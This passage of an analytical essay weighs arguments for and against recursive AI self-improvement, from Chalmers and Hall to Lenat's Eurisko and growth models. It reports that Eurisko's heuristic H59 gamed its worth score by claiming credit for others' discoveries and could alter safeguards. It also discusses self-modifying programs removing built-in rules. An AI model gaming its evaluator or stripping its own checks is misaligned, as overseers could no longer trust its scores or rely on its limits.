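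Chalmers defines AI, AI+ and AI++ in his paper. Massimo Pigliucci, who heard him present the argument in a talk, complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that he would not define them. Chalmers's definitions rely on the assumption that a single measure of intelligence applies to every system, which he accepts only as a simplification.

One of his arguments for premise 1 is that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, or simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. This does little to support premise 2, because a faithful emulation would only be as intelligent as the brain it copies, and its makers could have built it without learning how to make it cleverer.

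Premise 2 therefore needs what Chalmers calls an extendible method. LessWrong's *Extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* defines this as a method that people can improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. By that definition, extending the method leads almost trivially from AI to AI+. The substantive claim is that the first human-level AI will come from such a method. Programming is a good candidate, since nearly all software can be improved. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend that method. Artificial evolution, like programming, may be extendible, and this possibility connects de Garis's case to the threshold argument.

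The argument for premise 3 repeats the same reasoning. As Prinz (2013) restates it, intelligence of degree n leads eventually to intelligence of degree n + 1, whatever n is. But an endless series of improvements can add up to a limited total gain. Suppose the first successor gains 10 points on an intelligence scale, the next gains 5, the one after that 2.5, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points, so the machines never reach AI++ if it is 1,000 points away. The argument needs another premise about the size of the steps, and the economists' growth equations are largely an attempt to supply one.

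Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He lists three: disasters such as a nuclear war, disinclination, and active prevention. He keeps the definition narrow because "there will be AI++ unless something prevents it" would be nearly empty. Lack of ability is not a defeater, so if AI+ tried to build something better and failed, premise 3 would be false. Chalmers concedes that a shortage of resources could count as either a defeater or a lack of ability. This ambiguity matters in practice because a shortage of computing power is among the most likely reasons for the process to stall.

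### Hall's universality

Almost any computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and computer scientists call such machines universal. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asks whether learning has a similar threshold, which he also calls universality, at which a program can improve itself without limit. He also sets out arguments against such a threshold, mostly based on the limits of animals and earlier AI programs.

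Running faster does not make a machine universal. Hall uses Moore's law, the trend towards ever cheaper computing, to estimate that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast as a person thinks. It would produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. But the extra speed would not let it grasp an idea that was beyond it before.

One of Hall's arguments for universality comes from evolution. A search that builds structures faces more possibilities as the structures become more complex. Hall reasons that evolution should therefore have stalled at single-celled life, and that since it did not, something must keep narrowing the search as complexity grows. Programmers might be able to copy it. However, life remained single-celled for most of its history. Evolution may have had no special technique for narrowing the search, only a very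 large population and a very long time. In that case, software would need a great deal of computation to copy its success.

Hall also argues from human uniqueness. People and chimpanzees have almost the same genes, but by his figure there are only about 100,000 chimpanzees, and about that many humans are born every eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about 10 per cent larger than ours, yet their technology barely changed in 100,000 years, and they disappeared within 6,000 years of modern humans reaching Europe. Hall thinks a gap that large must come from a difference in kind, and that a general, unlimited ability to learn would be enough to explain it.

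Modern humans, like earlier humans, spent most of their history with slowly changing stone tools. Their technology began to advance quickly long after their brains had reached roughly their present form, so the brain alone cannot explain the timing. Language, larger populations and writing let each generation start from what the last one knew, so a modest difference in ability could grow into an enormous one. The threshold would then depend on societies as much as on brains.

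Hall finds the argument from the scientific community the most compelling. Individual scientists forget, grow old, and often become set in mistaken views, but the community replaces its members and, over time, its assumptions, and it has no apparent limit to what it can learn. If engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and have them work as a scientific community does. Hall concludes that universality is possible and that science is an example of it.

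The success of science is good evidence that a group can go on learning long after any one member would have stopped. It is weaker evidence for self-improvement, because science has added to people's knowledge and instruments without improving the brains they are born with. Hall could reply that statistics and computers made scientists better at discovery, which is improvement of the relevant kind, but a few centuries of success cannot show that there is no limit.

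Hall suggests that an average person may fall just below universality. He estimates that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, though he takes the figure from a website and concedes that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate. Self-improvement could therefore compound without limit only once there was a community of AIs as capable as research scientists. He expected this requirement to make any take-off slower than others feared. He also expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. Language models have since become capable programmers, so one of his reasons for expecting delay no longer holds.

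If Hall is right, people have already crossed the threshold collectively. Good imagined human intelligence being "left far behind". Hall concludes instead that machines would be faster and hold more information, but that people could still learn whatever the machines discovered, given enough time.

### Introspection as the threshold

In their July 2026 preprint *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose that the threshold is introspection. A system crosses it when it can obtain and use an adequate description of the part of itself it is trying to improve. It must be able to model its own workings, run the model to predict what it will do, compare the predictions with the results, and change itself accordingly. The definition does not require consciousness.

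The proposal carries von Neumann's machine over into software. The software counterpart of a machine that builds itself is a program that prints its own code, which programmers call a quine. Here is one in the language Python:

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The first part stores a template under the name `s`. In the template, `%r` marks a gap for quoted text, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The last part fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is the whole line. As with φ, the same text serves as instructions when Python fills it in and as material to copy when it goes into the gap.

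Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this trick is general. Let f be any procedure that takes the text of a program, always finishes, and returns the text of a program. By Kleene's second recursion theorem, there is a program e that does exactly what the program f(e) does. To get a quine, let f turn any text x into a program that prints x. Then e does what a program that prints e does, so e prints its own text.

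The program e can be found for any f in three steps.

1. For any program u, let d(u) be the program that runs u on u's own text and then runs whatever program comes out.
2. Let v be the program that turns any u into f(d(u)).
3. Let e be d(v). Running e means running v on its own text, which gives f(d(v)), and then running the result. Since d(v) is e, the result is f(e).

Here v does both jobs, as the program that runs and as the text it runs on.

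Zhang and colleagues choose an f that makes e simulate its own code for a limited number of steps. They then add an evaluator, which scores the simulation, and a modifier, which uses the score to write a changed version of the code. The changed version can then do the same.

### What Zhang and colleagues prove and what they conjecture

They prove that a program of this design can reach any other program through a finite series of self-modifications. In the proof, the evaluator accepts every change, and the program runs through all possible texts in order until it comes to the target. There are about 10³⁰ possible texts of just 100 bits. The theorem therefore shows that the program can eventually change any part of itself, but not whether it will improve. For safety, this means the program could in principle remove any rule written into its code, so anyone who wants a rule to be unbreakable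 must enforce it from outside.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a converse. Any finite program that can make every possible change to itself must contain a body, a description of that body, and an interpreter that reads the description. They assume that nobody supplies the program with its own code and that the program works out each change itself. They also appear to assume that each change requires writing out the whole new program. A program that overwrote one section in place could leave the rest unread, so it may not need a full description of itself.

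The assumption that nothing outside supplies the code is also easy to avoid in practice, because ordinary software can read its own files from a disk. Zhang and colleagues count this as dependence on external scaffolding, but a program can do it without a person's help.

A further theorem limits the evaluator. No general procedure can decide, for every possible rewrite, whether the rewrite is an improvement. This follows from Rice's theorem, a standard result that rules out general tests of what programs do. The evaluator therefore judges only behaviour it can observe within a fixed number of steps. The paper also shows that a suitably modified version of the program is equivalent to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving the change is worthwhile.

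It is still a conjecture that introspection is the threshold for sustained self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues suspect that systems below it accumulate errors and stop improving, while systems above it can continue, depending on their evaluators and goals. They report that language models show fragments of self-knowledge, but the evidence for even these is conflicting. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict the first. Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on grammar questions and found no such advantage.

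Zhang and colleagues suggest that one obstacle for language models is that they can't inspect their own weights, which would take up far more space than the text a model can read at once. They add that a model does only a limited amount of calculation for each word it writes, and that its statements about itself may repeat what people and other AI systems have written. These are reasonable explanations for why self-improvement stalls, but a poor evaluator would explain it too. Zhang and colleagues have no numerical measure of introspection, and they list as an open problem whether the change at the threshold is sharp or gradual, though a gradual change should not be called a threshold.

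### What has to be crossed

These authors often appear as successive statements of one idea, but they describe different thresholds.

| Author | What a machine must have | What is already above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | Enough parts, in an arrangement that can build from a description and copy it | Living organisms |
| Good | Intelligence far beyond any person's | No person, by definition |
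| Chalmers | Intelligence beyond the cleverest person's, reached by an extendible method | No person, by definition |
| Hall | An ability to learn without limit, which may take a community of researchers | The scientific community, and perhaps some individuals |
| Zhang and colleagues | A description of itself that it can run, judge and change | Programs they construct on paper, but no language model as far as anyone has shown |

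A bacterium is above von Neumann's threshold and far below Good's. The scientific community is above Hall's threshold, but it has no adequate description of the human brains that do its thinking, so it would not meet Zhang and colleagues' standard. Evidence that something has crossed one threshold is therefore not evidence about the others. In particular, von Neumann's construction does not prove that Good's explosion will happen.

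### Whether the inferences hold

Reproduction does not by itself raise intelligence. The quine above can print itself a million times, and the last copy will be no better than the first. Von Neumann's machine can pass changes on to its copies, which evolution needs, but the direction of change depends on selection.

The ability to build an equal also does not imply the ability to build a superior. Hall makes this point about people, who might one day build an AI as intelligent as themselves and still be unable to improve without limit. An AI that runs on ordinary computers can produce an equal in minutes by copying its own files, but building a superior requires a new idea, more computation or better data.

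The history of AI also counts against the idea that a builder needs a full description of itself. Researchers have improved AI for decades without one. They also did not need a full description of what they were building, because they specified an architecture and a training procedure and used gradient descent to find the weights. An AI could likewise build its successor by writing better training code, without inspecting its own weights. Zhang and colleagues could reply that this is not self-modification in their sense, but Good's argument applies whether a machine rewrites itself or builds a better one.

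Training also weakens the claim that machines below the critical size can build only simpler ones. A maker need not contain a complete description of its product, because much of the information in a trained network comes from its data, and much of the information in one of de Garis's evolved circuits came from repeated testing. A simple procedure can therefore produce something more complicated than itself if its surroundings supply the rest of the information. This must have happened at least once without any maker, because the first organisms came from matter that could not reproduce.

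### What a threshold argument has to assume

An argument that some level of ability sets off a continuing series of better machines needs all of the following assumptions.

1. Ability at building machines can be compared between systems. It doesn't have to be a measure of intelligence in general.
2. A more able machine can reach designs that were beyond its makers, and does not merely reach the same designs sooner.
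3. The improvements do not shrink so fast that their total stays small.
4. The method that produced the machine is one that the machine can extend.
5. The machine has an evaluator that can distinguish a better successor from a worse one, even when the successor is more intelligent than the machine.
6. Computing power, materials and the results of experiments arrive fast enough to support each new round.
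7. The machine, or whoever controls it, wants a better successor, and neither disaster nor deliberate prevention intervenes.
8. Machines just below the threshold cannot do the same thing slightly more slowly.

Von Neumann's construction shows that a machine can have more complex descendants, but it doesn't establish any of these assumptions. De Garis's makers also needed an evaluator, but now the machine has to solve that problem itself. Von Neumann could leave the problem to natural selection, but that is too slow for a machine meant to improve quickly.

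The assumption about machines just below the threshold distinguishes a threshold from a steady rise in ability. The best reason to believe it is that research involves many kinds of work. Suppose building a better AI takes ten kinds of work and machines can do nine of them. People must still do the tenth, and the process stops whenever people stop. A small further gain in ability, just enough for machines to do the tenth kind, would let the process run without people, which makes this a real threshold. Machines working unaided might still take years to build each successor, so crossing the threshold would not necessarily speed up progress.

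## The case that self-improvement stops short

Programmers have tried to write self-improving programs since the 1950s. Hall reviewed their efforts in 2007 and found that one program after another had improved for a while and then stalled at a disappointingly low level. Because of this record, sceptics call the belief in unlimited self-improvement the bootstrap fallacy.

Almost everyone accepts that improvement must end somewhere. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) cites physical limits on computation and games such as checkers, where perfect play leaves nothing to improve. The sceptics' case counts against Good's argument only if improvement ends early, while machines still depend on people for new ideas.

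Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster and is then used on its own code. He suggests that the first pass might make it 20 per cent faster, the second another 3 per cent, and that after a few more passes there would be no gain. Each new version runs faster but applies the same optimizations, so it soon has nothing left to improve. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that kept getting better at improving itself.

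### Three arguments for the bootstrap fallacy

Hall reports three arguments that indefinite self-improvement is a fallacy, although he rejects that conclusion. One is based on how animals and people learn. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but only up to a limit, and chimpanzees will never build an artificial chimpanzee, however long they try. People learn far more, but they do much of it in set phases of childhood and then settle into a stable understanding of the world. No known intelligence has improved itself at an ever faster rate.

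But no animal has been able to edit its own brain, so this is weak evidence about software, which programmers can edit and copy at will. Hall himself replies that the scientific community keeps learning even though individual scientists stop.

Another argument comes from the record of AI research. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, listed self-improvement among its topics. In 1958 John McCarthy, one of the organisers, proposed the Advice Taker, a program meant to learn from experience as effectively as people do. It inspired useful work on logic and planning but never learned in that general way. According to Hall, some of the systems that followed learned from experience, but only within an area their programmers had marked out, while others were general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

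Large language models have since crossed that divide. They learn from data, and a single model can write a web server, a chess program or a mathematical proof. The record up to 2007 is therefore evidence about the methods of the time, and was always a risky basis for a claim about all possible methods. But people design the training that gives the models these abilities, and a model that can write almost any program still needs a way to tell which program would improve it.

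The remaining argument is about inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Every learner needs one. Suppose a program must learn which mushrooms are edible from 20 yes-or-no features, which allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. For any combination the program has not seen, exactly half of the rules that fit its data classify the mushroom as edible and half as poisonous, so without a bias it has no basis for predicting either.

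A strong bias makes learning fast but prevents a program from learning some things. A program that considers only straight lines can learn one from two points, but it can't learn a circle from any number of points. Sceptics infer that any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited in what it can learn.

That inference depends on the bias staying fixed. Hall replies that a scientific community can try many biases and eventually find one that suits the problem. He also cites a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proved complete. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. This preference is a bias, but it makes longer explanations less likely without excluding any. No computer can carry out the method exactly, so Hall treats it only as a hint that approximations could go on improving. The sceptics' trade-off still applies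 in a weaker form, because a learner that excludes nothing may take impossibly long to learn.

### How AM discovered prime numbers and then ran dry

Discussions of the bootstrap fallacy most often cite AM and Eurisko, two programs by Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford. Hall finds this ironic because the programs came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted.

Lenat finished AM, the Automated Mathematician, in 1976 as his doctoral project. George Johnson, a journalist who interviewed him about it, reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that AM started with 115 basic concepts from set theory, such as equality and union. It also had 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, which Lenat calls "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982). One was to look for examples of a concept. Another was to make a more general version of any concept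 that had few examples.

Lenat gave AM no goal. The program altered and combined its concepts, scored the results for interest and kept the best. It got from sets to the natural numbers, and from the union of sets to addition and then multiplication. A heuristic to study the inverse of an interesting operation led it from multiplication to divisors. Another heuristic, to look at extreme cases, led it to the numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

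After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce nonsense, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that Lenat considered good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent. He first blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets rather than numbers, but adding new ones helped only slightly.

Lenat later gave a deeper explanation in *EURISKO* (1983). AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp. For example, its definition of a "set of sets" checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it got a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lenat came to think that AM had been exploring small Lisp programs, and that it succeeded because Lisp is so close to mathematics that short programs often define useful mathematical ideas. Once the definitions had grown from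 two lines to half a page, the same edits rarely produced anything useful.

### How Eurisko changed its own heuristics

Lenat planned for Eurisko to treat heuristics as one more subject to explore. At first this failed badly. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, some of them more than a page long, and altering them almost always made them useless. Over six years, Lenat divided the same information among dozens of labelled slots, and the average entry shrank from 60 lines to 3.

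In Eurisko, one slot of a heuristic held a quick test of whether it might apply, and another held a slower test of whether it did. Other slots held actions, such as defining a concept or making a conjecture, and a score for the heuristic's worth. Because each slot held one kind of code, Eurisko's changes were much more likely to make sense.

1. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record.
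2. Eurisko made a copy of H12 and changed "and" to "or" in the copy's quick test.
3. The copy passed its quick test much more often, but it was never truly relevant any more often than H12.
4. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.
5. Most of these rules were probably too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each of them only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept one rule and a variant of another.

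The program Eurisko learned something about how to improve itself, but only on a small scale. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. But it found no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

Some of Eurisko's changes went wrong. A heuristic called H59 quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat was excited until he saw that it added its name to the list of discoverers whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture. Eurisko's heuristics could change any safeguard he wrote, so he had to put some of the code where they could not reach it. Lenat had also hoped that Eurisko would rewrite its control code, but he reports that this always produced bugs.

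### The Traveller contests

Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a war game whose players design fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship involves about 50 choices, and a fleet may have 100 ships, so nobody can test every design. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, along with a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. According to Johnson, it ran about 10,000 battles.

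One of Eurisko's rules was to choose values that were nearly, but not quite, extreme. It ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most of its opponents in the 1981 national tournament had about 20 ships, each with one huge gun. In the first battle, Eurisko lost 50 ships and its opponent lost 19 out of 20, and Eurisko went on to win the tournament.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. Eurisko won again, this time with fast ships, most of which had no armour. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

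Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had mostly found loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

The second victory is the best evidence that Eurisko became better at improving its designs. Lenat said that a week would have been too short for the first year's search, but that the heuristics Eurisko had kept from 1981 still worked under the new rules. But Lenat also had a year to learn. While Eurisko was preparing for the first tournament, he reviewed its work every morning, deleting rules he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win and the program 40 per cent.

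### Why Lenat and Brown thought progress stopped

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown conclude that AM's main limitation was its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. They describe a second bottleneck, finding a suitable way to represent each new subject, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023).

A small calculation shows why representation matters. Suppose a program writes its ideas in a language of 10 symbols. There are 1,000 strings of three symbols, so a blind search soon finds any useful idea that short, but there are a trillion strings of 12 symbols. If the program has coined a word for each third of a 12-symbol idea, the idea is three words long. With the 10 symbols and three new words to choose from, there are 2,197 strings of that length. Progress can continue as long as something keeps supplying good new words.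 Lenat had supplied most of them for Eurisko, and he was trying to get the program to take over the job.

Hall's best reply is that evolution did not stall on the same problem. He quotes McCarthy, who was puzzled by how genes can describe such a variety of animals and still let small genetic changes have interesting effects. Evolution seems to have produced a good language for describing bodies. One of Eurisko's experiments supports the idea that the language matters. In a simulation of competing animals, random mutations achieved almost nothing, but progress was rapid once Eurisko had rules about which mutations belonged together. Lenat did not know whether anything similar happens in biology.

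Language models learn their internal representations from data and can make sensible changes to a long program, which Eurisko could not do. This removes much of the obstacle that stopped Lenat. It does not solve the problem of H59, a Eurisko heuristic that raised its own score by claiming credit for other heuristics' discoveries, because a system that can write better code can also write a more convincing way to cheat its evaluator.

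### What other researchers could not check

AM's reputation rested largely on what its author, Lenat, said about it. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, use the program to illustrate a wider problem in AI, and describe its techniques as "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up experiments to find out why it succeeded and why it failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, gives Lenat some credit for going back to explain the program's problems, which AI researchers seldom did.

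| Reported result | What outsiders could confirm | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AM found primes and other known ideas | The mathematics is correct | How much Lenat's choices steered it there |
| Eurisko won at Traveller twice | The tournament results, and the 1981 fleet, which a magazine printed | How much of the design was the program's |
| Eurisko designed a circuit that computes two logical functions at once | The published design | How many poor designs people had to discard |
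| Eurisko found useful heuristics | The examples Lenat printed | Whether they made the program better at finding more |

For recursive self-improvement, the most important question about Eurisko is whether its new heuristics were useful. Lenat could have run Eurisko with and without them and compared how quickly each version made further discoveries, but his 1983 paper reports no such test. A forum post, *Found*, reports that the source code of AM, and perhaps of Eurisko, has turned up in public archives, so others may now be able to run the test. Until they do, Eurisko is weak evidence for both sides, because it doesn't prove that self-improvement works or show exactly where it fails.

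### Chollet's argument that intelligence needs a setting

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence depends on the body, surroundings and culture that a brain works with, so improving the brain alone achieves little. He doubts that a human brain would survive for long in the body of an octopus. Children who grow up without human contact do not develop ordinary human abilities, and most people with exceptionally high IQs achieve nothing exceptional.

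Chollet adds that no individual could build a human-level AI. It would be the work of a civilisation, and civilisation already improves itself. Yet he judges that science advances at a fairly steady pace despite enormous growth in the number of scientists, because problems get harder and researchers spend more of their time keeping up with one another.

Much of Chollet's argument seems right, but it is a better reason to expect slow progress than to expect progress to stop. Culture matters, but so does the brain, since chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn physics. A language model also starts with a large part of human culture because it learns from human writing. And if civilisation is what improves machines, many copies of a capable AI could form a research community of their own, as Hall suggested. That community would still have to wait for experiments and new computer chips,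 and its rate of progress would depend on the returns to research.

### Thorstad's objections to the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt a stronger claim, that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they surpass people by orders of magnitude.

- So extraordinary a claim needs correspondingly strong evidence.
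- Good ideas become harder to find as a field advances.
- A single slow step can hold up a whole process, even if every other step becomes much faster.
- Computation needs hardware and energy, and physics limits both.
- Ability tends to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, steady gains have required exponential growth in computing power.

He also argues that the hypothesis lacks enough support. Chalmers, for instance, relies on the claim, which Yampolskiy calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. As evidence, Chalmers compares what Alan Turing could design with what an average person could. Both are within the human range, but the hypothesis requires the proportion to hold over many steps far beyond it.

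How ability compares with computing power depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of about ten to one. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 points. If computing power doubles every year, a program's rating rises by 50 points a year, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent who starts out equal grow exponentially, reaching about ten to one after eight years and a hundred to one after sixteen. The same program's progress can be described either way, so calling it "steady" doesn't settle how much more the program can do.

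Thorstad's objections are strongest against explosive growth. They are compatible with a modest version of Good's claim, in which machines take over AI research and keep improving at an ordinary pace.

### Klainerman's question about new concepts

In his October 2026 paper, Klainerman asks how self-improving systems could invent a new way of looking at a problem. He points out that today's systems optimise objectives that people give them, such as predicting the next piece of text or writing faster code. He asks what error measure would lead a program to calculus or the theory of evolution, and how a program could get from Newton's mechanics to general relativity by gradually reducing its error. He thinks that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion should explain how optimisation could produce new frameworks and keep producing them at an accelerating pace.

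Klainerman uses an example from algebra to show what would be missing. Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions, and his framework later transformed algebra. A machine that only proved theorems might match Abel without ever producing anything like Galois's theory. Klainerman adds that language models learn from finished writing, which leaves out most of the thinking that produced it.

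However, people had no error measure for calculus either. They valued it because it solved problems in geometry and physics that they already cared about. AM reached prime numbers through a general preference for extreme cases, without a score for finding primes. General relativity passed a numerical test soon after Einstein proposed it, by explaining a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. So an evaluator can sometimes recognise a good new framework without knowing in advance what it will look like.

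A new framework is harder to judge when it looks no better at first. When Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the planets, his predictions were not clearly more accurate than those of the old system. An evaluator that rewarded only immediate accuracy might have discarded the idea long before Kepler improved it. This is a serious problem for automated research, but scientific communities partly solve it by letting some members pursue unpopular ideas for years. A population of AI researchers could be set up to do the same, though this would use extra computing power.

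Klainerman also compares self-improving AI to the attempt to create life from ordinary chemicals. Biologists have reproduced many of the necessary processes separately, but nobody has made them sustain one another. In AI, too, improving the parts does not necessarily produce a process that runs by itself. The comparison has a weakness, because AI developers already have a working research process that includes people, and they can automate it one task at a time while it keeps running. Nobody yet knows whether they can ever remove people from it entirely.

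### What the "self" is

Asking whether people can leave the process raises the question of what the "self" in self-improvement is. Yampolskiy noted in 2015 that a system might replace nearly all its code over several generations, so the code could not be the "self". He suggested the term "recursive source-code improvement" to avoid the problem.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) raises a practical objection. Every loop of improvement uses some signal in place of human judgement, so it matters where that signal comes from. For code and mathematics, a program can often check the answer. Developers then train the model to be more likely to produce the text that led to correct answers. Progress on these tasks is real, but Salvaggio argues that it is not evidence of progress in other research skills, such as choosing a question or abandoning a bad approach.

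Salvaggio also doubts that a group of AI agents can replace a research community. The agents are usually copies of one model with the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound turns into noise.

One reply is that the loop can take input from outside. An experiment can give a result that none of the agents expected, which adds information they could not have produced through discussion alone. Developers can also train agents differently or give them different data. Good's argument doesn't require a lasting self either, only a better successor. But if a person must still decide which results matter, the loop can go no faster than that person.

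### What would count against the sceptics

No finite experiment can prove that self-improvement is unlimited, so a sceptic can always say that it will stall later. Researchers can, however, test the more specific claim that it stops while machines still need people to supply the ideas and judge the results. Neither higher test scores nor a larger share of AI-written code would refute this claim, because people might still be doing that work. Stronger evidence against it would include the following.

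- A system makes a long series of improvements with a fixed amount of computing power per round and no human editing. Later versions need less work than earlier ones for gains of similar size, as judged by hidden tests that the system cannot alter.
- Improvements that the system makes while working on one subject also help it to improve at subjects it has not practised, which would weaken the argument from inductive bias.
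- The system notices that its way of representing a problem has become inadequate, replaces it, and then makes progress that the old version cannot match with the same computing power.
- A model trained only on texts from before a major scientific discovery arrives at the central concept by itself. Training on old texts would make it easier to rule out the possibility that the model had simply read the answer.
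- Agents choose their own research questions over several years, and independent experts find the results as useful as those of a good human group, without having selected the best ones first.

Success on the first test would be the strongest evidence against the bootstrap fallacy. If the gains instead shrank towards zero in every well-run trial, even as the underlying models became much more capable, sceptics would have far better evidence than they got from Eurisko.

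## The case that acceleration depends on returns to research, not on a level of intelligence

Good expected an explosion once machines surpassed people at designing machines, and the sceptics expect self-improvement to stall before that. Economists who study AI research instead ask how much sooner the next improvement arrives when the machines used in research become slightly better. On this view, progress speeds up if the effect is strong enough, whatever level of intelligence the machines have reached, and slows if it is weak, unless people keep adding researchers and computers.

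### Machines have long helped to build machines

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding points out that people have always used their existing tools to make new ones. Computer programs now do calculations that no person could do, and engineers in almost every field depend on them. Machines with some superhuman abilities have therefore been helping to build better machines for decades, without an intelligence explosion.

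Vinding takes an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design its chips, and faster chips let those computers run better simulations and take over more of the engineers' work on the next generation. Yet Naam observed in 2010 that Intel's growth was slowing, like that of most large technology companies. Vinding expects AI to run into similar limits. He thinks even a million times as many programmers would soon be held up by shortages of hardware and energy, so the real question is whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

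Intel's feedback loop ran for decades without runaway acceleration, but people still did much of the work, so other loops may behave differently. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI may differ from earlier tools in how much of the work it takes over. As AI does more of the research, each advance in software speeds up a larger part of it.

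### Yudkowsky's returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to make Good's argument quantitative by asking what return an AI would get from reinvesting its intellectual work in faster computers or better algorithms for itself. He illustrated the question with a nuclear pile but warned that he was not arguing from the analogy.

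In a nuclear pile, a neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons. Each neutron leads to k new ones on average. If k is 0.9, 100 neutrons lead to 90 more, those lead to 81, and so on, until the reaction dies out after about 1,000 neutrons in all. If k is above 1, the number of neutrons keeps growing until something stops it.

The delay between generations matters too. In the first working pile, built in Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The growth was slow because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of the fragments of split atoms. Without those late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

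Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1 because performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested. For example, 1,000 units of work might yield a gain of 3 units, since 1,000 is 10³. Reinvesting that gain brings the total to 1,003 units, which yield about 3.001, so the process stops almost at once. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as he suggests it has been for the world economy, and growth speeds up gradually. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.

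Yudkowsky leans towards expecting an intelligence explosion. One of his reasons is that human ancestors became much more capable without needing exponentially more evolution for each step. Another is that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains. These are reasons to expect a higher k for AI than for human civilisation, but they don't establish its value. Yudkowsky called for explicit formulas that researchers could check against history, and economists already had a suitable formula.

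### A simple growth equation

Let A be the level of a technology. For AI software, A can stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. Let L be the research input. A standard equation for the growth rate of A is

growth rate = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra research helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling L makes growth about 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, then each time A doubles, the same research input produces growth only 71 per cent as fast as before.

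Now suppose AI supplies a share s of the research input, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in A raises L by s per cent. The share is 0 if people do all the work and can be 1 if AI does all of it, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. L then varies as A^s, so the growth rate varies as A^(sλ − β). Growth accelerates only if sλ is greater than β.

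The following values are illustrative.

| λ | β | s | Time for each doubling of A, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 41% longer |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15% longer |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 | The same |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 7% shorter |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 15% longer |

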